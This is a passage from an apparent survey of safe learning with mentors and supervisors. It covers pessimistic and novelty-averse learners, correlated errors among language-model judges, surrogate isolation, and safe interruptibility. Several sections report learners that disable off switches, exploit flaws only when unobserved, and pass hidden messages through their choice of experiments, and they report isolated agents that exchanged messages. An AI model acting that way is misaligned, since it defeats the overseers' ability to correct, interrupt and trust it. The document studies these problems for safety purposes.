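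A pessimistic learner will rarely try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it better policies. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and asks if

X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the learner asks with a probability of 15%. It also asks whenever Y is zero, which means that every policy open to it could earn nothing at all under some model it takes seriously. The true rewards always exceed some positive amount, and Cohen and Hutter prove that this second condition occurs only a finite number of times.

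Like Mentee, this learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking. It also has a safety guarantee that covers its whole lifetime. Given an event E from a suitable class, such as a particular kind of explosion, and a small probability δ, a learner that is pessimistic enough will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it.

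The designers don't have to describe E to the learner, or even think of it. As long as E has never happened, no observation can rule out a world that turns bad as soon as it does. A sufficiently pessimistic learner takes this possibility seriously for every event in the class. The argument that an optimal learner must try everything uses the same reasoning, with a possible heaven in place of a possible disaster.

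The learner therefore also avoids good events that have never happened before. A medical learner with enough pessimism would never be the first to cause a cure if the cure belonged to the class. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their theorems don't limit how long the learner may take to catch up with its mentor, and calculating its beliefs would be intractable in general. They hoped that practical approximations would preserve the results.

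### Distance from known states

Plaut and colleagues base the decision on a simpler comparison. The learner describes each state with n numbers, so a state is a point in n-dimensional space and similar states lie close together. There are infinitely many states, and the learner may never see the same one twice. It starts with no knowledge of the environment, never uses the rewards, and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

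At each step, the learner does the following:

1. A prediction program, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action.
2. The learner searches the unfamiliar states in which it has asked for help and the mentor took this same action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a limit ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

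The learner also asks the mentor at random from time to time, to keep training the prediction program. The comparison has to be with states in which the mentor took the same action. If a drone is close to a state in which the mentor climbed, that is no reason to think it can dive.

### Local generalisation

The rule works only if nearby states are also alike in what is safe. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Suppose the learner is in state s and takes the action that the mentor chose in another state s′. The assumption is that

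|chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's action for s − chance with its action for s′| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where L is a fixed number. They give the example of a doctor who examines a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and later a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.2 per millimetre, applying the first decision to the second patient adds at most 0.02 to the risk.

If the risk jumped for any spot larger than 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad measure of similarity, and the state description would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner does not need to know L or have the full description, but it must be able to measure the distances correctly. The same group showed earlier that without local generalisation a learner cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

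### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof converts a known result about prediction into one about safe learning, in three steps.

The argument starts with a program that predicts the mentor's action and then always receives the right answer. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known and not too complicated class, existing algorithms make roughly d × log T mistakes in T steps, where d measures how complicated the class is. If the program instead receives only about k of the answers, chosen at random, its expected number of mistakes is at most about (T/k) × d × log k.

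The second step adds the distance rule. Whenever the learner makes a mistake without asking, its state is within ε of one in which the mentor took the same action. By local generalisation, the mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.

The last step of the proof converts risk into lost reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst mistake can lose no more than the total reward from all steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret is at most (T + 1) times the limit on the added risk. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state, so if the learner falls into a trap that the mentor avoids, the regret includes all the reward lost as a result.

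The designer still has to choose k and ε. Asking more often reduces mistakes, and a smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but causes more requests. Plaut and colleagues set

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1))

Up to constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes is then T^(1/(2n+2)), and the added risk is T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying the added risk by T gives a regret of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of requests grows at the same rate. The exponent is less than 1, so the average regret and the share of steps with a request both go to zero as T grows.

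These limits go to zero very slowly if the number of dimensions, n, is large. After a million steps, T^(−1/(2n+2)) is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.1 for n = 2, but 0.53 for n = 10. With ten dimensions, the limit would fall to 0.1 only after 10^22 steps. With a thousand dimensions, which is few for a camera image, it would still be 0.99 after a million steps.

The learner has to ask in enough places to have a known state near every new one. If the states fill a line of length 1 and the learner runs for a million steps, ε is 0.001, and the learner can cover the line with 1,000 pieces of that length. If the states fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, ε is about 0.28 for the same number of steps. The pieces are much coarser, but covering the cube still takes the equivalent of about 285,000 of them.

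Danger does not cause this slow progress. Plaut and colleagues note that the exponent is exactly the same in earlier work on infinite worlds where every error is recoverable. They expect an initial set of recorded examples to greatly reduce the number of requests, because the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

A more serious practical problem is that the learner must recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which no existing method can do. The blocker in Road Runner, for example, apparently missed a danger that looked unfamiliar. The learner also cannot discover that it could do better than its mentor, because it never uses the rewards.

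### An imagined loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to a learner that maximises reward, but makes it averse to novelty. The learner is a version of AIXI, an idealised learner that weighs all computable environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner treats a reward of −L as also possible, where L is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new and could lose a great deal. "Golden handcuffs" are pay arrangements that make an employee reluctant to leave.

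Before each step, the learner calculates the best value it can expect. If this is −1 or less, a mentor takes the step. Suppose there is a probability p that every reward from now on will be −L. Since no other reward can exceed 1, the expected value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L = 1,024, a probability of about 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor.

This probability comes from the learner's prior beliefs. For any event that a program can recognise, they include environments that behave normally until the event happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Each extra bit needed to describe the event halves its weight. Until the event happens, these environments predict the same observations as their normal counterparts, so experience cannot make them less probable relative to those counterparts. When the event happens for the first time, the expected value drops.

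Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the learner never causes E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that does not depend on the event. This improves on the 2020 theorem in two ways. It leaves no probability δ of an exception, and the necessary L does not depend on how complicated the environment is.

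A larger L also requires more precedents. If L is 100 times the minimum for some event, the learner cannot cause the event until it has happened at least nine times. If a mentor causes a catastrophe, the learner hands over control immediately afterwards, and a mentor can then limit the damage or shut the learner down.

The protection is strongest for events that are easy to describe. A reactor passing a set temperature might take few bits to describe, while a gradual loss of public trust might take many. For an event that takes 100 bits, L would have to be more than 10^30, even if C were zero.

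### What the large loss costs

The learner's aversion to novelty stops it from exploring, so it also hands over to a mentor at random times. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it then learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps. Over T steps, the number on which it falls short by more than a given amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

The limit in the proof becomes much weaker as L grows. Its main terms add up to

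(4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) + 6(L + 1)²) × T^(2/3)

for a learner with one mentor, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This limits the sum, over T steps, of the squared gap between the mentor's value and the learner's. Protecting against an event with one more bit requires doubling L, which roughly quadruples the limit.

Suppose L is 1,024 and the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, so that w is 2^(−100). The squared gap on any step is at most 1, and the proven limit on the average falls below 1 only after about 3 × 10^25 steps. Until then, the theorem guarantees nothing about performance. As with the other theorems, the learner may do much better, but someone would have to show this in experiments. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments must establish whether designers can find an acceptable balance between performance and safety.

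### How often the mentor acts

If no mentor is already in control at step t, a random period begins with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for

ln t / (6(1 − γ))

steps. The periods become rarer but longer. They have to be long enough for a mentor's strategy to pay off, or the learner could underestimate it. With γ = 0.99, a period near step one million lasts about 230 steps, and rewards after its end have only about a tenth of the total weight.

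The algorithm does not start a new random period while another is running. Near step one million, the probability of starting one is 1%, so the learner acts for 99 steps on average before a mentor takes over for 230. The mentors' share is 230 / (99 + 230), or about 70%. The same calculation gives the following figures for γ = 0.99:

| Near step | Learner acts for, on average | Mentor then acts for | Mentors' share of steps |
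|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 99 steps | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 999 steps | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 9,999 steps | 461 steps | 4% |

A learner that looks further ahead depends on its mentors for longer. With γ = 0.999, each period is ten times as long, and the mentors would still take about 78% of the steps around step one billion.

These figures cover only the random periods. The learner also hands over when its expected value is too low, but the expected number of such steps is limited for its whole life. The limit is

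(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1/w)

With L = 1,024, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), this is about 7.1 million steps. Most of them could come early, when the learner has little evidence that its rewards will stay good.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer could run their learner exactly. They suggest that neural networks might approximate it, since some researchers attribute their success to a similar bias toward simple explanations. However, training does not normally teach a network to estimate accurately how likely very rare disasters are, and the safety theorem depends on those estimates.

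They also point out that the learner cannot tell good novelty from bad. If a result takes more than human skill, so that no mentor can achieve it, a large enough L prevents the learner from achieving it too. More adventurous mentors would widen what the learner can do, but someone would have to show that they were safe. The mentors must avoid the bad event even when they take over in a situation the learner created.

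The learner might also build a successor without the same restrictions. A mentor could take control of the original learner but might be unable to stop the successor.

### Declining to act

All these learners need someone to ask. Plaut and colleagues leave open how a cautious learner could manage without help, but suggest that it might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. A person who recovers from serious food poisoning, for example, may be more careful about food afterwards.

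A learner without a mentor could at least abstain when it is unsure. Suppose abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives at most 1 per step but could carry a penalty of any size. This is easier than the Heaven or Hell problem because one option is certainly safe, but no rule can keep regret below a fixed limit in every such world. If the learner always abstains, it misses a total reward of 1,000 over 1,000 steps in a world where acting always gives 1. If it has even a 1% chance of acting before it has any evidence, it loses 10,000 on average in a world where the first action carries a penalty of a million, and this expected loss grows without limit as the penalty increases.

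The learner needs a safe place to start, because even if states are similar, acting could be equally disastrous in all of them. Suppose it knows that acting in one state gives a reward of 0.6, and that the reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. It can then act anywhere within 6 units of that state without getting a negative reward. If it finds that acting gives a reward of 0.3 at a distance of 5 units, it can go 3 units beyond that point in the same direction.

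The learner can expand its safe region in this way, but it has to stop where the reward falls to zero. If better states lie beyond a dangerous area, it will never discover them. A mentor who knows the way past the danger could lead the learner there, providing guidance as well as permission to act.

### Matching and exceeding the mentor

The theorems differ most in whether the learner can do better than its mentor and in whether they count its earlier mistakes.

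| Learner | Hands over when | Matches the mentor | Exceeds the mentor | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action | Yes, with mistakes counted from the start | Yes, if the mentor is not optimal: it approaches the best possible policy | A finite list that contains the truth, and a mentor who avoids every trap |
| Cohen and colleagues | It expects to learn from the mentor's behaviour | In the limit, from wherever it has got to | Not guaranteed, but it did so in one simple experiment | Its own plans are safe when it does not ask |
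| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than its own worst case, or that worst case is zero | In the limit, from wherever it has got to | Not guaranteed | Someone can approximate intractable beliefs without losing the safety result |
| Plaut and colleagues | The nearest state in which the mentor took the same action is too far away | Yes, with mistakes counted from the start, but very slowly in many dimensions | Not guaranteed, and it ignores the rewards that would show it how | It measures the similarity of states perfectly |
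| Ebtekar and Cohen | Its expected value is −1 or less, or at random | On almost all steps eventually, from wherever it has got to | Not guaranteed, and ruled out where it would require a simple event that no mentor has caused | Someone can approximate beliefs that no computer can calculate |

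## Do the stand-ins have to be independent of the learner and of each other?

Hibbard's design needs a great many surrogates, which Hibbard wanted to be independent of the learner and of each other. Independence could mean that the learner does not control the surrogates, that they do not communicate with each other, or that they do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Each kind of independence removes a different danger. If the learner could tell the surrogates what to do, it could act through them, and the ban on its own actions would be worthless. If the surrogates could communicate, they could pool what they know about people and carry out a plan together. If they tended to make the same mistakes, designers could not rely on one to catch another's error.

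Stand-ins can have one kind of independence without the others. Two copies of a program that cannot exchange messages will probably still make the same mistake in the same situation. Two pilots from different flying schools may talk by radio and still notice each other's errors. The learner might still control a surrogate that never communicates with another surrogate.

### Surrogates that talk to only one person

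Hibbard wanted to isolate the surrogates so that none could model society the way the server of his fictional company Omniscience did. A surrogate built on a language model already has a general model of society from its training text, but it lacks specific, recent details, such as who in a certain town trusts whom this month. Omniscience's server depended on such details, and isolation withholds most of them. A surrogate could still learn some from its one person, who may talk about colleagues and relatives. If that person is a finance minister, the surrogate could do great harm without knowing much about anyone else.

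Isolation also makes it harder for surrogates to act together. Without communication, one surrogate cannot easily persuade a guard to leave a door unlocked just when another persuades a thief to try it. But surrogates can have a combined effect without coordinating. If a million copies of one model share a false belief about a vaccine, each may advise its own person against it, and vaccination rates will fall across the country. Using different models would help only if they did not share the belief.

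Isolation may also be hard to enforce. Hibbard's surrogates talk to people who talk to each other, so a message could pass from one surrogate to another through these people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Even perfect isolation would protect people only while the surrogates are working, because the learner combines all their conversations into a model of society that the acting agent later uses.

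Isolated surrogates cannot carry out experiments that need several actors. Suppose the learner has to find out whether two drones can safely fly through a gap side by side. If two isolated pilots each enter the gap at a random 1% of moments, both will be in it only by chance, at about one moment in 10,000. A learner that needs to know how an evacuation or an auction works faces the same problem on a larger scale.

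Designers could work around this by giving each surrogate its own instructions, so that the surrogates carry out the experiment without any of them knowing the whole plan. The designers would then have to devise the experiment themselves and check that the combined actions are safe, even if each action is harmless alone.

### Several mentors and one fatal choice

The number of stand-ins also affects the risk. Suppose a learner has five mentors whose errors are independent, and each has a 1% chance of making a fatal choice in a given situation. If any mentor may act alone, and each faces the situation once, the chance that at least one makes the fatal choice is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If the system acts only when all five agree, the chance of a fatal choice is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion.

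If a tenth of each mentor's errors instead come from a cause that affects all five, such as a power line missing from the map they all use, then all five make the fatal choice together in about 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of cases. That is ten million times as often as with independent errors.

| Who may act | Errors | Risk with five mentors | Risk with twenty mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one mentor | Independent | 4.9% | 18.2% |
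| Any one mentor | A tenth shared | 4.5% | 16.6% |
| All must agree | Independent | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10^40 |
| All must agree | A tenth shared | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

If any mentor may act alone, extra mentors add risk, though shared errors reduce it slightly because the mentors make mistakes on the same occasions. If all must agree, extra mentors reduce the risk only until shared errors account for nearly all the remaining risk. In this example, a second mentor lowers the risk to about 1 in 900, and the other eighteen barely lower it further.

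Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee that the learner causes no simple event before some mentor has caused it applies when any one mentor may act. The learner avoids only what all its mentors avoid. If the penalty L is just large enough for the theorem, the protection against an event ends once any mentor causes that event by mistake. A larger L requires more precedents, but these could come from different mentors. Each mentor may also have to take over in a situation that another mentor created, so a mentor that is safe alone may not be safe in a group.

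Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors because the learner eventually does about as well as the best of them. But a learner that divides its random handovers among more mentors learns less about each. In the earlier example, the largest term in their limit on lost performance is 25 times as large with five equally likely mentors as with one mentor.

A designer could treat all five as a single mentor that acts only when they are unanimous. The learner would then encounter a mistake only if all five made it. But careful mentors often disagree about harmless matters. If each independently chooses the usual safe action 90% of the time, all five choose it only 59% of the time, and the system needs a safe fallback for the remaining cases.

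*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a compromise for programs that generate text or other output. The algorithm picks one of k models at random, draws an answer from it, and is more likely to accept the answer if other models would also give it. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains. The designer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe. At s = k, the algorithm gives a random model's answer, as when any mentor may act alone. A smaller s makes the output safer but leads to more abstentions. Abstaining works for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but not for an agent that has to act, such as a drone that must land because its battery is running out.

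### How often language models make the same mistakes

Designers who buy AI mentors from different companies may still get mentors that make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

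Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A designer therefore can't assume that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

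Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' agreement about them may have been correct. Still, the judgments of 20 language models are clearly far from independent.

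Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.56, where 0 means two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

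Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three leading models count as about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, openly available models were less correlated, at 0.21, and count as about 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

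The example in which a tenth of the mentors' errors had a shared cause corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, so it was optimistic by these standards. If five mentors' errors had a correlation of 0.56, all from one shared cause, the mentors would agree on the fatal choice about once in 180 cases. A single mentor would make that choice once in 100, so adding the other four would cut the risk by less than half.

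Other tasks have produced similar or higher correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models when they made rough estimates of quantities, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged only 5.5% of the items as possibly mislabelled, and removing them made little difference. The audit was relevant because a wrong answer key marks every correct model wrong, which can make errors look shared.

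People may offer more variety than models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, five human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 would count as about 2.8 independent ones, while five models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as about 1.2.

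The correlation between two models also depends on the task. The forecasting errors of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. The two papers may have used different versions of the models, but a designer who had seen only the second paper might have thought Claude and Gemini were safely independent.

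Mixing strong and weak models is one way to reduce shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one averaged only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker models made more mistakes. If all mentors must agree, a weak but different mentor can still block a fatal choice, though it will also block more harmless ones, whereas if any mentor may act alone, the weak mentor's mistakes add to the risk.

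### When every mentor is wrong

Correlations between pairs of mentors do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three mentors each make 100 decisions. In one case, all three err together once, and each errs alone once. In another, each pair errs together once while the third mentor is right. Each mentor makes two errors in both cases, and each pair errs together once, so the correlations are identical. Yet a rule that requires all three to agree fails once in the first case and never in the second.

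Chen (2026) measured such joint failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 language models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted a joint failure rate of about 2.1%. With only 17 cases, the true rate is uncertain, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

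In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. If the models erred independently and equally often, each would need to be wrong about 49% of the time, barely better than guessing, to produce that many shared errors.

All these models were answering questions, not choosing actions in a dangerous environment. Designers would have to measure joint failures on the kinds of decisions their mentors will face, which is difficult when the failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that five mentors unanimously make a fatal choice in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous situations, designers would need about 3,000 representative test cases with no such failure. Confirming the figure of one in ten billion the same way would require about 30 billion test cases.

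## Can the learner influence those who act for it?

Even stand-ins with independent errors offer little protection if the learner can steer them all. How far it can do so depends on what it may send them. The table lists five arrangements for a drone and its pilots, from the least influence to the most:

| The learner sends | The learner decides | The stand-in decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Every manoeuvre |
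| One report at the end | What the finished model contains | Every manoeuvre before the report |
| A request for help | When the mentor flies | What the mentor does |
| An action that a supervisor may replace | The manoeuvre, unless the supervisor objects | Which manoeuvres to replace, and with what |
| An experiment for a surrogate to carry out | A whole series of manoeuvres | Whether to carry it out |

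Hibbard's learner sends its surrogates nothing and reports once, after their work has ended, so his proof does not cover the last three arrangements.

### Experiments that the learner proposes

Surrogates may never try the action whose effects the learner most needs to know, so a designer might let the learner propose experiments, such as asking a pilot to fly at 70 km/h into a headwind. But the learner then acts through the pilot. If pilots carry out every proposal, the learner can bring about any flight it could have flown itself, so the ban on its own actions doesn't prevent any of those flights.

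A reviewer can reject proposals that look dangerous. Reviewing proposals is easier than supervising a drone in flight, because a proposal can wait while the reviewer consults a colleague or runs a simulation. The reviewer will still miss dangers that nobody understands yet, and those that arise only when several individually harmless experiments combine.

The learner also still chooses which of the acceptable proposals to make. If 1,024 experiments look equally harmless, choosing one conveys ten bits of information. A series of 100 such choices conveys 1,000 bits, enough to send a 125-character message to anyone who knows the code and sees which experiments take place. If training rewards the learner for approved proposals, it will come to favour those that merely look safe to this reviewer, much as the learner in Road Runner came to favour a death that the blocker missed.

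Designers could take the choice of experiment away from the learner by drawing experiments at random from an approved list. With 1,024 experiments on the list, the learner would wait 1,024 rounds on average for the one it needed. Designers could instead use a fixed formula to pick the experiment expected to yield the most information, regardless of reward. The learner could then no longer use the surrogates to collect reward, but someone would still have to review the experiments, since a very informative one can also be very dangerous.

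### What a replaced action teaches

Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 and action B gives 10, but B is dangerous in a way that the reward does not reflect. The supervisor always replaces B with "wait", which gives 0.

If the learner credits this result to B, it wrongly concludes that B gives a reward of 0, so it chooses A. It will believe this only until it tries B without a supervisor. If the learner credits the result to "wait", it learns nothing about B, and its estimate for B stays where it started, perhaps at 7 because similar actions gave high rewards. The learner then keeps proposing B, receives 0 each time, and may take B as soon as the supervisor leaves.

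*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting outcomes to the action that was taken, since the learner would otherwise credit them to actions that never happened. It also warns that a learner may come to rely on the program that corrects it, and suggests training the learner's proposals. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a penalty that encourages the learner to propose acceptable actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term that pulls each proposal towards its replacement. If a drone proposes to bank by 30 degrees and the program allows only 10, training moves the next proposal closer to 10. The program then has to intervene less often, but this shows only that the learner can copy the program in the situations where it intervened.

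*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) penalizes the learner heavily for actions that a human blocks. When the learner tries to step into a lava pit, the human blocks the move, and the learner stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or less. It isn't told that a human intervened, so it attributes the loss to the action it tried. A program stores each blocked action and continues to block it, so in a small world the human can "retire" once the learner has attempted every catastrophic action.

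Abel and colleagues' supervisor can work with imperfect estimates of each action's value. If every estimate is wrong by at most β, the supervisor can allow every action whose estimate is within 2β of the highest. It then never blocks the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the learner's whole future, but their proof covers a single action, and repeated mistakes could add up to more.

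A penalty may also teach the learner to behave well only when it is observed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test world in which stepping on a certain tile is punished only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there in half of the episodes, and the learner can see whether it is. The tile lies on the shortest route to the goal, so the learner earns most by using it whenever the supervisor is away.

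If the supervisor never leaves, the learner does not have to be safe on its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a learner need not lose reward. Its supervisor is a perfect filter that replaces an action only if that action could lead to a state where failure may become unavoidable. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner credits each result to the action it proposed, even if the filter replaced it.

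According to their theorem, the learner stays safe throughout training. As long as the same filter stays in place afterward, a policy within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered world is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward. The theorem does not show that the learner will stop proposing dangerous actions. Where waiting is best, B is exactly as good as "wait" while the filter is on, so an optimal learner may propose B forever.

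Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car. One filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still reach a safe stop. With this filter, the learner broke no safety rule in five training runs on each of two tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as two learners without a filter. Another filter used a neural network to estimate safety. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered learners committed.

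### Algorithms that ignore the supervisor, and algorithms that adapt

Whether a learner tries to get round its supervisor depends on how its algorithm estimates future reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows this by adding a function, P_A(a|π,s), to the usual model of reinforcement learning. It gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without a supervisor, this equals π(a|s), the probability that the learner chooses a. In the example with A and B, P_A gives B a probability of zero and adds π(B|s) to the probability of "wait". The function may depend on the learner's whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who first tests the learner in a simulation.

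A learner can put itself in situations where interventions are rarer, for instance by hiding or by disabling its off switch. It can also change the actions it proposes so that the supervisor no longer intervenes. Langlois and Everitt worked out which algorithms give the learner a reason to do either.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates a value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. When action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

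r + γ × max Q(s′,a′)

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state. This assumes that the learner will get its own best action at the next step, so future interventions never lower the estimate. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum. "Empirical" Sarsa takes the action that really happens next, so an expected intervention lowers the estimate. "Virtual" Sarsa draws an action from the learner's policy, whether or not the supervisor would allow it, and therefore ignores interventions as Q-learning does.

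Suppose one door leads to a room where the learner could choose B, and another leads to a room where it can only choose A. In earlier, unsupervised attempts, the learner found that B gives a reward of 10. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa assign the first room a value of 10 and enter it, although the supervisor will block B there. Empirical Sarsa assigns that room a value of 0 and takes the other door. Evolution strategies try many variants of the whole policy and keep those that collect the most reward, so they can find any way around the supervisor that increases reward.

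If the supervisor blocks B from the start, B is never executed, so the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply. They require every action to be executed again and again in every state.

In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the learner chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in 10% of cases gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task pays 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw pays 1 more in each. When the learner enters the real task, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the learner 3. Each algorithm settled on the same behaviour in all 100 training runs, and the average rewards follow from the rules:

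| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | The real task | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The simulated task | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | The real task | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An honest learner would have averaged a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat this with a policy that behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward function is flawed.

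It can also be harmful for a learner to ignore changes to its actions. In another test, a learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left their off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers could get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the changes caused by the off switch and the whisky differently. If the record shows the step the learner intended after drinking, Q-learning will treat the random step it took instead as a consequence of drinking and avoid the whisky.

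### Safe interruptibility

The idea of a learner that ignores interventions goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to at most 0.5 per step, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

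Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy. The probability of action a becomes

θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

Here π is the learner's own policy and π_INT is the policy an interruption imposes, such as stepping back from a cliff. I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_INT, θ can rise towards 1 in a way that still lets π become as good as the best uninterrupted policy. In effect, the learner comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

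Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning ignores interventions when it learns and that ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa also ignores them if it updates its estimates with actions drawn from its own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference depends on whether an algorithm can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning can. Langlois and Everitt's results correct this, because virtual Sarsa learns about its own current policy and still ignores interventions.

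The theorem requires θ to stay below 1, since the learner must sometimes go uninterrupted to keep exploring. The schedule θ = 1 − 1/ln t, for example, satisfies the proof. Under it, about 7% of interruptions would fail to take effect near step one million, which is far too many at the edge of a real cliff. The proof for Q-learning also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out traps.

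"Safely Interruptible Agents" extends safe interruptibility to an idealised learner for all worlds that follow computable, deterministic rules, including worlds with traps. This learner does well only on average over time, and it explores at random forever, so a fatal action that stayed available would eventually kill it. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what the learner learns, but it does not protect anyone from an irreversible action.

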